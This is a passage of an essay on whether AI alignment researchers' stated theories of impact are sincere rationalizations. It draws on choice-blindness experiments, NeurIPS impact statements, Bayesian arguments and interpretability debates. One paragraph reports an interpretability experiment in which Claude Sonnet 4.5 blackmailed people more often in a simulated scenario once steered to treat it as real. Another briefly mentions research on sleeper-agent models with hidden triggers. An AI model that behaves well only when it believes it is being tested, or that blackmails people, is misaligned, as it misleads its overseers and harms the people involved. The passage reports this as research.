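The same team later found the effect with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, moral judgements and political attitudes. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Each participant saw 20 pairs and typed explanations for ten choices, five of which the computer had swapped. Participants pointed out only 27 of the 160 swaps (16.9 percent) at the time, and 37.5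 percent of them reported at least one. That share rose to 75 percent when the researchers asked afterwards whether anyone had noticed a problem with the task. Taya and colleagues warn that some of the late reports may have been guesses.

The Singapore team also measured how explaining a choice affected the preference. After choosing, participants rated every face individually. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected face's rating from the chosen face's, in standard deviations of that person's ratings. Among the 25 people who completed both parts of the study, the gap averaged 0.68 for pairs where they had only made a choice, 0.91 where they had also explained it, and 0.38 where they had explained a choice they hadn't made. About two weeks later, the three averages were nearly equal, between 0.54 and 0.58.

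So writing down reasons for a choice may make people like it more, at least for a while. But the participants also saw the face again while they typed, so the writing may not be the cause. If the effect is real and extends to larger decisions, requiring a theory of impact halfway through a project could make the author more committed to it, when the requirement is meant to prompt second thoughts. An effect that disappears within two weeks would matter little for a year's work, unless the researcher keeps repeating the explanation to supervisors, funders and conference audiences, as researchers usually do.

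### Did they really not notice?

A recent experiment challenges the usual reading of choice blindness. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that participants notice more than they say. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs in each of 30 trials, and swapped the picture in eight. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps as they happened. When the researchers then revealed the trick and showed all the pairs again, participants identified 84 percent of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. During the trials, an eye-tracker had also recorded the size of their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. On average, the pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at expected ones, even when the participant said nothing.

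Ten people did not mention any swaps during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. One participant looked surprised at the first two swaps, then calmly explained a choice they had not made.

These eight people resemble the grant applicants more than they resemble rationalizers, though on paper they look like rationalizers. They knew that the choice was not theirs and gave reasons because the situation seemed to demand some. If this is common in choice-blindness experiments, many of the false explanations that the literature treats as sincere were not. Rationalization is hard to distinguish from embellishment even in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows exactly which choices are false.

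The experiment doesn't settle the question for earlier studies, though. Participants had five seconds to look at each test picture before they spoke, and they saw eight swaps instead of three, so noticing was easier. Wider pupils show that the brain responded to an unexpected picture, but not that the person consciously knew about it. People who have just learned about a trick may also work out afterwards where it must have happened. A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, also found swaps that participants noticed but did not report.

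Nisbett and Wilson's point would still hold even if everyone noticed every swap, because people can know which photograph they picked without knowing why they picked it. Similarly, a researcher rarely forgets which project she chose, but she could still be wrong about why she chose it.

### A use for rationalization

Sincere rationalization may have a purpose. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that it transfers information from one part of the mind to another. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms rather than from weighing consequences. These influences can contain useful information. A habit survives partly because it worked before, and a norm may persist because groups that followed it did well. But people can't use that information in deliberate reasoning, because it isn't stored as a belief.

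On Cushman's account, a person who rationalizes acts first, then works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action reasonable, and adopts them. The resulting explanation of what caused the action is false, because the person didn't reason that way before acting. Rationalization can still be useful, because the beliefs may be true and the desires worth having, and the person can now apply them to new cases.

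Suppose a researcher always feels uneasy about a complicated method until somebody has tried a simple one. She picked up this unease from a supervisor and a few embarrassing results, not by reasoning. When a student asks why she insists on trying a simple method first, she says that simple methods often turn out to be just as good. That isn't how she became uneasy, but it is true, and it helps the student. It also helps her if she remembers it the next time she gets attached to a complicated method of her own.

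In cases like this, a rationalization can become a sound reason, provided later decisions depend on it. If she adopts the belief but keeps choosing the way she did before, she has only gained a better answer for the student.

The argument is theoretical, and the benefits of justifying a choice afterward depend on where the original impulse came from. Habits and instincts contain good information about the things that shaped them. A researcher's taste in projects develops through years of feedback about which experiments work, which papers reviewers accept and which results colleagues admire. Reasons drawn from that taste may be reliable guides to producing good papers. They deserve less trust as guides to lowering the risk from future AI systems, because the researcher has had almost no feedback about that.

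### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. Unlike a grant application, the statement was meant to make authors think about harm as well as benefit. The stakes were also lower, because the conference told authors that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of the statement, although the call for papers did allow rejection on ethical grounds.

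For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements in random order and grouped their contents by theme. They concluded that researchers had most likely written the statements towards the end of their projects, because the statements described work in retrospect. The researchers had little choice, because the conference announced the requirement when many of the projects were already well advanced.

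In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) found that statements across the whole set of 1,898 papers averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10 percent of papers effectively declined to give a statement. The share was 25 percent in theory and 1 percent in research on the social aspects of machine learning. Three quarters of theory papers therefore included a statement, even though the conference had explicitly allowed theorists to decline.

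The statements tended to emphasize benefits over harms. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" per statement, compared with 3.6 related to "negative", and 1.3 related to "strength", compared with 0.6 related to "limitation". The measure is crude, as the researchers say, and misses sentences such as "this could be used in hospitals", which is plainly meant as praise. But Nanayakkara and colleagues saw the same tendency when they read the texts. Some statements left out harms, and others added a brief caveat at the end, such as a remark that military use was possible.

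A positive slant could come from self-interest, but authors may also have misunderstood the task. Ashurst and colleagues note that funding applications often ask for a "broader impact" section that emphasises benefits, and some authors may have written what they were used to writing. The instructions were brief, and authors interpreted them in very different ways, with some discussing only technical benefits to their own field.

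There is slightly better evidence about how much thought went into the texts. Both studies cite a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of 50 people, most of whom had submitted to the conference. A majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Many were nonchalant about the requirement or saw it as a burden, but 16 percent had sought outside help, and some supporters of the requirement most valued the thinking it required. An hour is enough to write 169 sincere words about a project one has already thought about, but not to discover that the project was a mistake, and the paper was already finished by then.

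The statements were also vague about who would have to act. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample, 64 percent mentioned who might be affected, though often they named only a field such as healthcare. Only 24 percent indicated who might be responsible for preventing harm, and another 7 percent made recommendations without assigning them to anyone. About 10 percent mentioned when consequences might occur, usually no more precisely than "in the long run". These percentages concern responsibility for harms, so they don't show how many authors could have named a decision-maker who would use their results. But they suggest that a general instruction to discuss impact seldom leads authors to identify the people involved.

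Most of these statements seem thin rather than dishonest compared with the grant applications. This is roughly what we would expect if researchers embellish to win money, since NeurIPS authors had little to gain from a grand prediction. The comparison is loose, though, because Chubb asked people what they believed, while Ashurst's and Nanayakkara's teams analysed what people wrote, and a short, bland statement may be sincere or cynical. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts.

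### A form for existential risk

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed something closer to a theory of impact for AI safety in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Their "X-risk sheet" (short for "existential risk sheet") is a form that researchers fill in and attach to a finished paper. Researchers first explain how the work is intended to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and which hazards or failures it affects directly. They then describe a future scenario in which this line of research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Further questions cover weaknesses, such as results that depend on strong assumptions or a method that relies on people being reliable.

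Another part deals with the danger that safety research will also make AI systems more capable. Authors must explain why their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and describe how it might hasten the risks it is supposed to reduce. Such a form is harder to fill in without thinking because it requires authors to argue against themselves, which most impact statements don't.

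The sheet has no questions about why the authors chose the project, when they first thought of the scenario, or what finding would have made them stop. A researcher who planned the work around a particular hazard and one who thought of the hazard while preparing the appendix could give identical answers, and both could believe them. The question about how the work "is intended" to reduce risk may even make the second researcher's position worse, because it prompts them to describe a plan they never had.

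None of these studies measured whether alignment researchers believe the theories of impact they write. The dispute over whether people in the field deceive themselves rests on personal impressions. Anonymous interviews like Chubb's could show how many alignment researchers knowingly exaggerate, if the interviewees trusted the promise of anonymity in a field where a few funders and employers know almost everyone. Identifying researchers who sincerely believe their own rationalizations would require comparing the reasons they give with what they do when those reasons fail.

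## Is a justification worse for having been written after the choice?

A justification written to fit a choice already made is weaker evidence that the choice was good, because the author would probably have found one even for a bad choice. The justification may still be true, though, and a lot of good research began before anyone could name a use for it.

### Writing the conclusion first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, argued for suspicion with a parable in *The Bottom Line* (2007). Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Various signs give imperfect evidence about which one. For example, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains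 the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B and omits any that favour box A. A "curious inquirer" starts at the top of the sheet, lists all the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes that box B has an 85 percent chance of containing the diamond.

The two sheets may look much the same. But if the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number, whereas the arguer would have kept the conclusion and looked for other signs. The arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. Yudkowsky calls the arguer's procedure rationalization in a follow-up, *Rationalization*. A hired arguer is strictly an embellisher, but a sincere rationalizer's conclusion is just as uninformative, since it too would have been the same whatever the signs.

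The signs are still some evidence. Box B does have a blue stamp, and a reader who suspects that the arguer left things out can look at box A. Yudkowsky meant the parable as a warning about one's own thinking, and cautioned against using it to dismiss other people's arguments.

Real researchers also tend to keep their conclusions open to revision. One commenter on *The Bottom Line* imagined someone who starts with an estimate of 65 when an unbiased look at the evidence would give 45. While arguing for 65, the person notices some of the contrary evidence and settles on 55. This halves the error, and further rounds may remove most of the rest. A researcher who is attached to a project but takes some objections seriously is somewhere between the inquirer and the arguer.

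*Against the Bottom Line*, a response to Yudkowsky, considers the quality of the process that picked the conclusion. People might decide whether to repair their brakes by following the car's manual, taking their mother's advice or consulting a Ouija board, and then make up arguments for their decision. The arguments don't affect what happens on the road, but the manual is a much better guide than the Ouija board. Similarly, a student who takes a project on the advice of an excellent supervisor may have a good project and a worthless justification. A reader who knows how she chose it should have a higher estimate of its value before reading her statement.

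### How much a plausible story proves

Bayes' theorem shows how far the statement should then move that estimate. Write V for "the project is valuable" and S for "its author has a plausible story about its impact":

P(V | S) = P(S | V) P(V) / [P(S | V) P(V) + P(S | not V) P(not V)]

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for alignment research. Suppose that 20 of every 100 projects are valuable. Authors are intelligent and well read, so they can produce a plausible story for 95 percent of the valuable projects and 80 percent of the worthless ones. That makes 19 valuable projects with a story and 64 worthless ones. A reader who learns that a project has a plausible story should raise their estimate of the chance that it is valuable from 20 percent to 19/83, or about 23 percent.

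Suppose the reader learns instead that the project has passed a test, such as beating a baseline on a good proxy task. Valuable projects pass 70 percent of the time and worthless ones 10 percent, so 14 valuable projects and 8 worthless ones pass. The estimate rises to 14/22, or about 64 percent. The test rejects six valuable projects, whereas the demand for a story rejected only one. The test is still far more informative, because a valuable project is seven times as likely as a worthless one to pass it, but only about 1.2 times as likely to come with a plausible story.

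Asking for a story still helps somewhat. Only 17 of the 100 projects lack one, and just one of those is valuable, so if an author tries hard and can't produce a plausible story, the estimated chance that the project is valuable should fall from 20 percent to about 6. The requirement catches projects that nobody can defend reasonably well, but it does little to rank the other 83.

It matters when the author writes the story, because the timing affects the 80 percent. An author who abandons a project once its pathway fails will never submit a story for many of the worthless projects, while one who is keeping the project anyway has good reason to look for another pathway.

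### Nineteen attempts

The search can be long. Suppose that a project is worthless, so that every pathway anyone proposes for it is false, and that a false pathway has a 10 percent chance of looking sound to a careful reader. If the author proposes one pathway, the reader will be fooled 10 percent of the time. If the author can try 19 independent ones, which is how many appeared on one well-known list of reasons for doing interpretability, the chance that at least one looks sound is

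1 − 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.86

Seven attempts are enough to bring it above one half.

Repeated attempts also raise a valuable project's chance of having a pathway that looks sound, but that chance has less room to rise. Suppose the project has one true pathway, which looks sound 70 percent of the time, and 18 false ones. The chance that at least one looks sound is 1 − 0.3 × 0.9¹⁸, or about 95 percent. If the author named a single pathway in advance and it looks sound, the reader's estimate that the project is valuable should rise from 20 percent to 64, as with the test above. If the author tried 19 and shows only the best, it should rise to only about 22. The text could be identical in both cases, and the reader could examine it equally carefully. To keep the overall chance of being fooled at 10 percent after 19 attempts, the reader would have to accept only about one false pathway in 180.

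A researcher who considers 19 projects, examines one pathway for each and takes up a project whose pathway looks sound can still use the 64 percent estimate, because each project had only one chance to pass. The estimate falls sharply if she keeps the same project and tries different pathways. The real advantage of back-chaining is that it lets her change projects, and she loses that advantage if she refuses to give up her first idea.

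Independence is a strong assumption. Pathways for interpretability often share a premise, for instance that the features researchers find are the ones the model uses. If all 19 looked sound or unsound together, 19 attempts would be no better than one and the chance would stay at 10 percent. Real sets of pathways presumably fall between this case and full independence. An author who publishes all 19 also lets readers see how many there were, and some projects do help in several ways. Readers can't account for the number of attempts when the author discarded 18 pathways privately, perhaps in a few seconds each and without remembering them afterwards.

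### The favourite project that is also the best

Gregory Lewis gives another reason for doubt in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In his example, Oliver tells Eleanor that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too.

Lewis asks how often one option should come top on two different measures. If the measures are unrelated and there are 50 options, the best option on one has a 1 in 50 chance of being the best on the other. Usually the measures are loosely related, so the best option on one is likely to be good on the other but unlikely to be the best. Part of the reason is chance, since many options are nearly as good on the first measure and one of them will probably do better on the second. There are also trade-offs at the extremes. In the general population,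 good runners tend to be good throwers, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. It is less surprising for one option to come top on both measures when there are few options, the measures are closely related, or a few options are far better than the rest.

Lewis's examples include people who chose a career, later joined the effective altruism movement, and then found that the career they already had was the best way for them to do good. Lewis admits making similar arguments for charities that fight global poverty, and doubts that the decision to stay in medicine was based on the merits. An alignment researcher would fit the pattern if they loved the mathematics of sparse autoencoders, then became worried about AI risk, and then concluded that sparse autoencoders were the best response to it.

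The argument is about claims that a favourite option is also the best by another standard. Lewis finds it much less suspicious when someone says that the option is also fairly good by that standard. Most theories of impact claim only that a project would help, so the objection as written does not apply to them, but it does apply to the thought that usually accompanies them, that the researcher has no reason to consider doing something else.

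A researcher's enthusiasm and skill make her project more likely to succeed, whereas Oliver's enthusiasm for opera doesn't make opera any better at improving human welfare. If results on topic A would be twice as valuable as results on topic B, but she would get three times as much done on B, she should choose B. If results on A would be 50 times as valuable, no plausible difference in enthusiasm would make up for it. How far a researcher's fit with a project can justify choosing it therefore depends on how widely projects differ in importance. Someone who agrees with Wentworth that most of the field is working on the wrong problems will think fit justifies very little.

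### Where a reason came from

Rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it is called the genetic fallacy. In a related distinction, philosophers of science separate discovery, or how a person arrived at an idea, from justification, or what supports it. The student read about auditing only because she had a form to submit by Friday, but that doesn't affect whether her reason is true. It is true if auditors do need stable features.

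This defence works best when readers can check the justification without trusting the person who offers it. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* asked whether there are formats that a clever arguer can't sabotage. Another suggested a proof that a machine can verify, and thought something similar might be possible in science if onlookers could verify the experiments. Most of a theory of impact is instead a forecast about what developers will do and what future AI systems will be like. Readers can check some of the steps, but for the others they have to rely on the author's judgement, so it matters whether the author was trying to get those steps right.

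Lewis illustrates this with a friendly Christian apologist who argues that God exists. A listener who finds the case persuasive should still discount it somewhat, because an apologist has probably selected the evidence. This reduces the weight of the apologist's overall verdict, but it doesn't disprove God's existence or refute any particular argument. A reader can likewise discount a researcher's verdict on her own project while taking each of her arguments seriously.

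Lewis also warns that accusations of bias are easy to make and to return. Oliver could tell Eleanor that she is biased against the opera, or that people who work in it know things about its benefits that outsiders don't. Interpretability researchers could reasonably claim similar inside knowledge of their own field. Lewis suggests that one way to tell inside knowledge from bias is to compare people who encountered the opera before they thought about human welfare with people who thought about welfare first. If their conclusions differ, the order is influencing somebody's judgement, though the comparison alone doesn't show whose.

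### Discoveries nobody could have justified

The strongest opposition comes from people who think that demanding a theory of impact damages research. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the source of the figures on how many newcomers choose interpretability, drew strong disagreement from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who said it applied the wrong type of reasoning to novel science. Ngo argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to explain the practical value of astronomy. Ngo thought that alignment researchers focused too much on back-chaining and most machine learning researchers too little. Later in the discussion, Ngo objected to arguments of the form "I don't see how X", because nobody sees how to do X until someone invents a technique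 for it.

In a 2025 comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which DeepMind's interpretability team explains its change of direction, Ngo wrote that he expected thinking in terms of theories of change, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years to steer people away from important contributions. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories.

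Segerie had replied that the earlier version "proves too much". An astrologer could also defend astrology by pointing out that nobody foresaw the uses of electricity. Unforeseeable benefits can be a reason to prefer one line of research to another only if there is some reason to expect more of them from that line.

Ngo did offer such a reason, saying that interpretability seemed the best route to a principled understanding of how deep learning works. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people who want that understanding should work directly on mathematical theories of deep learning and use interpretability to find out where the theories break down. The commenter gave the example of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how extremely wide networks learn. Ngo replied that such a theory would not do much to connect neural networks to the real world they learn about. Like an argument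 over a theory of impact, this dispute is about which steps lead to which result, but the result is understanding and no decision-maker is involved. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* likewise defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks partly by arguing that such an understanding makes it easier to work out what is going on inside them.

Segerie later accepted part of this. Reviewing the 2023 essay, Segerie wrote that it had dismissed the real value of mechanistic explanations and scientific understanding, but that its advice about the field's priorities still seemed right.

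David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, told Galileo's story in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a reply to the DeepMind team. In 1609 Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, ground better lenses from Murano glass and showed the Venetian senators ships that were fifty miles away. They saw the military use and doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had long wrestled with the great questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help with them. Bau agreed and added to the text that Copernicus had proposed a moving Earth sixty years earlier and that Galileo found the idea compelling. So Galileo had no theory of impact in the sense of a benefit to society, but he had a question and could tell which observations would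 bear on it.

A list of great discoveries also leaves out the failures. Newton spent years on alchemy, but nobody cites that work as a reason to follow one's curiosity. To learn how often research without a planned use turns out to be useful, one has to count all of it, including the projects that produced nothing useful.

### What medical patents cite

Medicine has something close to such a count. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) linked 365,380 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), almost everything the agency funded from 1980 to 2007, to later patents. About 8 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, while 31 percent produced research that a private company's patent later cited. Less than 1 percent led directly to a patent on a drug that reached the market, and 5 percent produced research cited in such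 a patent. Most of the practical use therefore came through other people, who read the published work and built on it.

Li and colleagues then compared basic with applied research. Since these terms have no agreed definition, they used several measures. Private patents cited research from 35 percent of the grants that were about a disease and 30 percent of those that were not. Grants for research on patients and grants for other research were cited at almost the same rate. Research that wasn't about a disease seemed to take longer to lead to patents on marketed drugs, but it also went on leading to them for longer.

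About a quarter of the grants answered an NIH call for work on a particular problem, while others funded projects that scientists had proposed themselves. This is the comparison most relevant to alignment. The two groups led to similar numbers of patents, with slightly more drug patents from the work the NIH had requested. Companies seem to have been about as likely to eventually use the results whether the NIH or the scientists had chosen the problem.

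Li and colleagues point out that basic research was nearly as productive as applied research, which should trouble people who doubt its value. But they found little evidence for its champions' frequent claim that it is much more productive. On these figures, ignoring applications makes little difference to a scientist's productivity.

The study's data have weaknesses. Applicants may cite a paper in a patent for legal reasons without having learned much from it. Software classified grants as disease-oriented by looking for disease terms in their abstracts, so a biologist's grant would count if she studied yeast out of curiosity and mentioned cancer to please the reviewers. Adding justifications afterwards could therefore have blurred the difference between the groups. The study also counts how many grants led to any patent. If curiosity-driven research usually produces nothing but occasionally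 produces something like electricity, as Ngo's examples suggest, this count would not capture how much the rare successes matter.

It is also unclear how well the result transfers to alignment. Drug companies search the medical literature because they can profit from it, and thousands of people are paid to notice useful findings whose authors had no use in mind. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues found that NIH funding causes companies to patent more, using quirks in the agency's rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Alignment research has far fewer potential users, mainly a handful of AI developers and governments. The patent links also took up to 25 years to accumulate, and a finding that takes that long to make advanced AI safer is worth much less if dangerous systems arrive in five.

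### Would someone else have done it?

Even a useful result adds little if another group would have published it the following month. A critic raised this objection to Perez's way of choosing projects, which the critic described as forward-chaining from whatever seemed quick and easy while paying attention to what other people were talking about. The critic argued that projects chosen this way reliably produce publications and discussion but have almost no counterfactual impact, because someone else would probably have done something similar.

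Perez replied that people who don't like the resulting research shouldn't take the advice. Perez wrote that the approach makes sense if some existing research agendas are promising and too few people are working on them, since a fast worker might then double the good work on one. If the agendas are poor or already have enough people, it is the wrong approach. Perez had also back-chained to some projects, including work on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly when a hidden trigger appears. The disagreement seemed to be mainly about whether alignment lacks ideas or people to carry them out.

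The answer probably differs between parts of the field. The critic's objection is most convincing where newcomers are plentiful, as they were in interpretability when Segerie counted them, because if one student drops an obvious experiment, another will soon run it. The objection is weaker when a new model has just appeared and only a few people have access to it. Getting a result six months early can also matter when the systems change every few months, even if someone else would eventually have found it.

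A project's popularity is weak evidence about its author's honesty, though. Perez described the method openly and didn't pretend to have reasoned backwards from a safer world. The critic would have made the same complaint about someone who had carefully reasoned backwards to an experiment that three other groups were already running.

### The case against curiosity

In reply to Ngo's 2025 objection, another commenter said that curiosity had driven most of their own research, but also, until recently, most of the AI progress that was now causing alarm. The commenter suspected that some of their interests, such as an early one in cryptocurrency, had done more harm than good, and hesitated to encourage other people to pursue their own.

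Ngo replied that the early AI researchers did try to understand thought. On this view, the rise of deep learning interrupted that effort, as the field turned to improving easily measured scores. Ngo admitted that it is easy to fit history to one's theory after the event. The reply is also not very reassuring about the future, because understanding intelligence well would presumably help people build more capable systems as well as safer ones.

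The discovery of induction heads, which Segerie thought researchers had picked because they were easy to study, is a small example of the unplanned benefits Ngo predicted. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford University page defending the field, reports that it led to better state space models, an alternative design for language models. The page also mentions a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, which its inventors used to find a record-breaking classifier. But both benefits went to people who wanted AI to perform better. In the later review, Segerie judged that interpretability had not yet boosted capabilities significantly, and largely withdrew an earlier warning that it might do harm. If that is right, the unplanned effects so far have been too small to worry about, but also too small to be a strong argument for the research.

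The DeepMind team took a different view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It conceded that the most important insights may well come from undirected exploration, though its members disagreed about how much weight to give this. The team thought some of the field should work that way, but that such work was already over-represented, and it was advising the next person deciding what to do. Although the first ten people to explore a subject freely might be invaluable, the hundredth might add almost nothing, so the hundredth can't rely on Newton's example to decide what to do.

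### Exploring without a cover story

The DeepMind team also praised a group at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that often works without a defined task. One of its projects began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it more likely to treat its situation as real use rather than a test. The model blackmailed people more often in the simulated scenario, which showed that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. Another project started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to that character. This gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team thought the project might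 have produced nothing if the researchers had insisted on a task from the start.

The DeepMind researchers attributed the group's success to excellent judgement and early access to new models, and expected many readers to have neither. They advised those readers to explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a difference. They didn't mind if readers chose the task after having the insight, but they considered it a bad sign about the project if a genuine effort turned up no such task.

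A test chosen late is much better than a story written late, because a worthless insight will usually fail the test. But here too, repeated attempts make a chance success more likely. If a team tries its insight on 19 tasks and succeeds on one, it has learned very little, and its readers will also learn little unless the team reports the 18 failures.

A researcher who is exploring can say so. The student who wanted to know how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space could write that she finds the question interesting, knows of no decision the answer would change, and wants three months to see whether it leads anywhere. A funder could judge that proposal by the question, the student's record and the cost. On the numbers above, adding a paragraph about deceptive AI should raise the funder's estimate by about three percentage points, and by less if the funder knows she wrote it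 last. If she claims that developers could use her features to catch deceptive models, she needs to show that the features catch deception that a linear probe misses, and that some developer would hold back a model because of it. She needs the same evidence whether she thought of the claim before her first experiment or just before the deadline.

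## Which features of a statement suggest rationalization, and how can it be tested?

The best evidence of rationalization is what a researcher does after someone refutes the stated pathway to impact. A funder usually has to decide long before that, with little evidence besides the statement, and its tone is almost no help.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for verbal traces of invented reasons in a later round of the choice-blindness experiment with swapped photographs. Excluding the swaps that participants noticed left 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of choices the speaker hadn't made. The team counted hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, nouns for particular features of a face, and first-person pronouns, which liars had used less often in earlier research. Two of about 50 comparisons were significant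 at the 5 percent level. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns and slightly more positive adjectives. Chance would produce two or three such differences in 50 comparisons, and neither appeared in the original 2005 experiment. Participants may have noticed more swaps than they admitted, as Grassi and colleagues found in their version, but in that case even knowingly invented reasons sounded like real ones.

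A reader does better to look at what a statement commits its author to. The specimens below are invented.

### No result could count against it

> Whatever we discover about these features, our findings will inform future work on transparent AI.

A statement suggests rationalization when it says the project will be useful whatever it finds, such as "If the features turn out to be stable, that will inform future work, and if they turn out to be noise, that will inform it too." Rationalization tends to produce such sentences because the author is keeping the project anyway, so a specific claim only gives critics something to refute. She drops specific claims as they run into trouble and has no reason to add new ones.

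Psychologists have observed this retreat in arguments about religion and politics. In *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (2015), religious participants faced with facts that threatened their worldview gave reasons for their beliefs that were harder to test. Political partisans in the same position were more inclined to call an issue a matter of moral opinion than of fact. Untestability also seemed to strengthen belief. Justin Friesen, one of the researchers, describes an experiment in which highly religious people reported stronger beliefs if they had heard that belief in God would always be untestable than if they had heard that science might one day investigate it. The four experiments had 575 participants. But few people care as much about a research project as about their religion, and these results don't show that most vague writers feel threatened.

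A reader can ask the author, "If this were wrong, what would you expect to see by next summer?" "I don't know yet" can be an honest answer from someone two weeks into a project. Another good answer is that both outcomes would be useful, provided that each calls for a different action. For example, a study of whether a company's probe still works on its newest model is useful either way, because the company will keep the probe if it works and replace it if it doesn't.

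### Nobody has to act

> This research will help the AI community to deploy advanced systems responsibly.

An impact statement may be a rationalization if it says the result will help "the AI community" but doesn't identify anyone who could use it in a decision, such as whether to release a model. An author who chose her project for its mathematics didn't need a decision-maker in mind, so she probably has none when she later has to describe the project's impact. Naming one is also risky, because a reviewer could check the claim with that person.

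The obvious test is to ask who would act differently because of the result, and what they would do. Sometimes the author has an answer she can't publish. A company may have told her in confidence about a weakness in an unreleased model, which she can explain to the funder privately. Or her first users may be other researchers, as they often were for the medical grants whose results appeared in other people's patents. She can then name those researchers and the work they would build on hers.

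The absence of a named decision-maker is more informative than the presence of one. Fast Track Impact (2016), a consultancy, compared impact plans that had earned good ratings with plans that hadn't, and reported that the successful ones were specific about audiences, methods and dates. The comparison was informal, and a good rating doesn't show that a plan had any effect on the world. If reviewers reward names, embellishers will supply them to please reviewers. A missing decision-maker is therefore a better sign of rationalization than of embellishment, because someone who is rationalizing may never have thought about users.

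### "Understanding", but no question

> By understanding how language models represent concepts, we will be better placed to align them.

The claim that a project will improve understanding and thereby help alignment is attractive to a researcher who is rationalizing. Any competent study adds to somebody's understanding, so that part of the claim is nearly always true. Wanting to understand was also probably her real motive, so she can write the sentence sincerely. The doubtful part is that this understanding will lead to alignment, because she hasn't described the steps in between.

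*Impact stories for model internals* includes scientific understanding among its pathways but ties it to a specific question, whether a model's processing tends to involve planning towards a goal or is more like a collection of rules of thumb. Some accounts of how AI could become dangerous depend on planning, so the answer would make those accounts more or less credible, and it may be hard to get comparable evidence from the model's behaviour alone. A researcher who wrote this down could tell when she had answered the question, or at least when she had failed to.

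A reader might ask a researcher, "What will you be able to answer at the end that you can't answer now?" An explorer can reply that she doesn't know yet and will spend the next month looking for a good question. The Anthropic researchers who began with "What is the Assistant?" were in roughly that position. An explorer has nothing to rationalize if she makes no promise about alignment.

### The reasons don't respond to the results

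> January: Our features will let developers detect deception before release.
>
> November: Our features will let developers edit models safely.

The student who switched from auditing to model editing after the probe result could have written these statements, if she left that result out of the November text. In the other version of this sign, the November text is identical to January's. In both cases the author treats the project as settled, so she either doesn't mention a bad result or looks for another reason to justify the project.

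This is the most informative of the four signs because it compares a statement with events, but it is easy to misread. A theory of impact should often stay the same. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* expects it to remain stable throughout a focused project. It describes a project in which two researchers wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that was present in all its training data. They tried several methods that failed and changed the dataset, but kept the same goal. The failures were evidence against the methods, not against the importance of the goal, so the researchers had no reason to rewrite their theory of impact.

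Changing the reason can be innocent too. *How unpredictable is research impact?* examined 209 cases in which British universities had claimed an impact in the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, and the original grant application could be traced. In 76 percent of the cases, the claimed impact was in line with what the applicants had anticipated. In roughly a quarter it wasn't, though those projects had an impact too. The sample leaves out projects that achieved nothing, and universities chose which benefits to write up, so the figure doesn't show how often predictions come true. It does suggest that a change of pathway is common in successful research.

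The main test is whether the author will discuss the change. A reader can fairly ask, "Could I see last year's version, and what made you revise it?" An author with a sound reason can usually answer in two sentences. Many forms have no space for such an explanation, so its absence from the document alone is weak evidence of rationalization.

### Two weaker signs

An author who lists many pathways to impact can still defend the project if any one of them fails, and the pathways may all depend on the same premise. A reader can ask which pathway the author would keep if she had to choose one, and whether that pathway alone would make the project worth doing.

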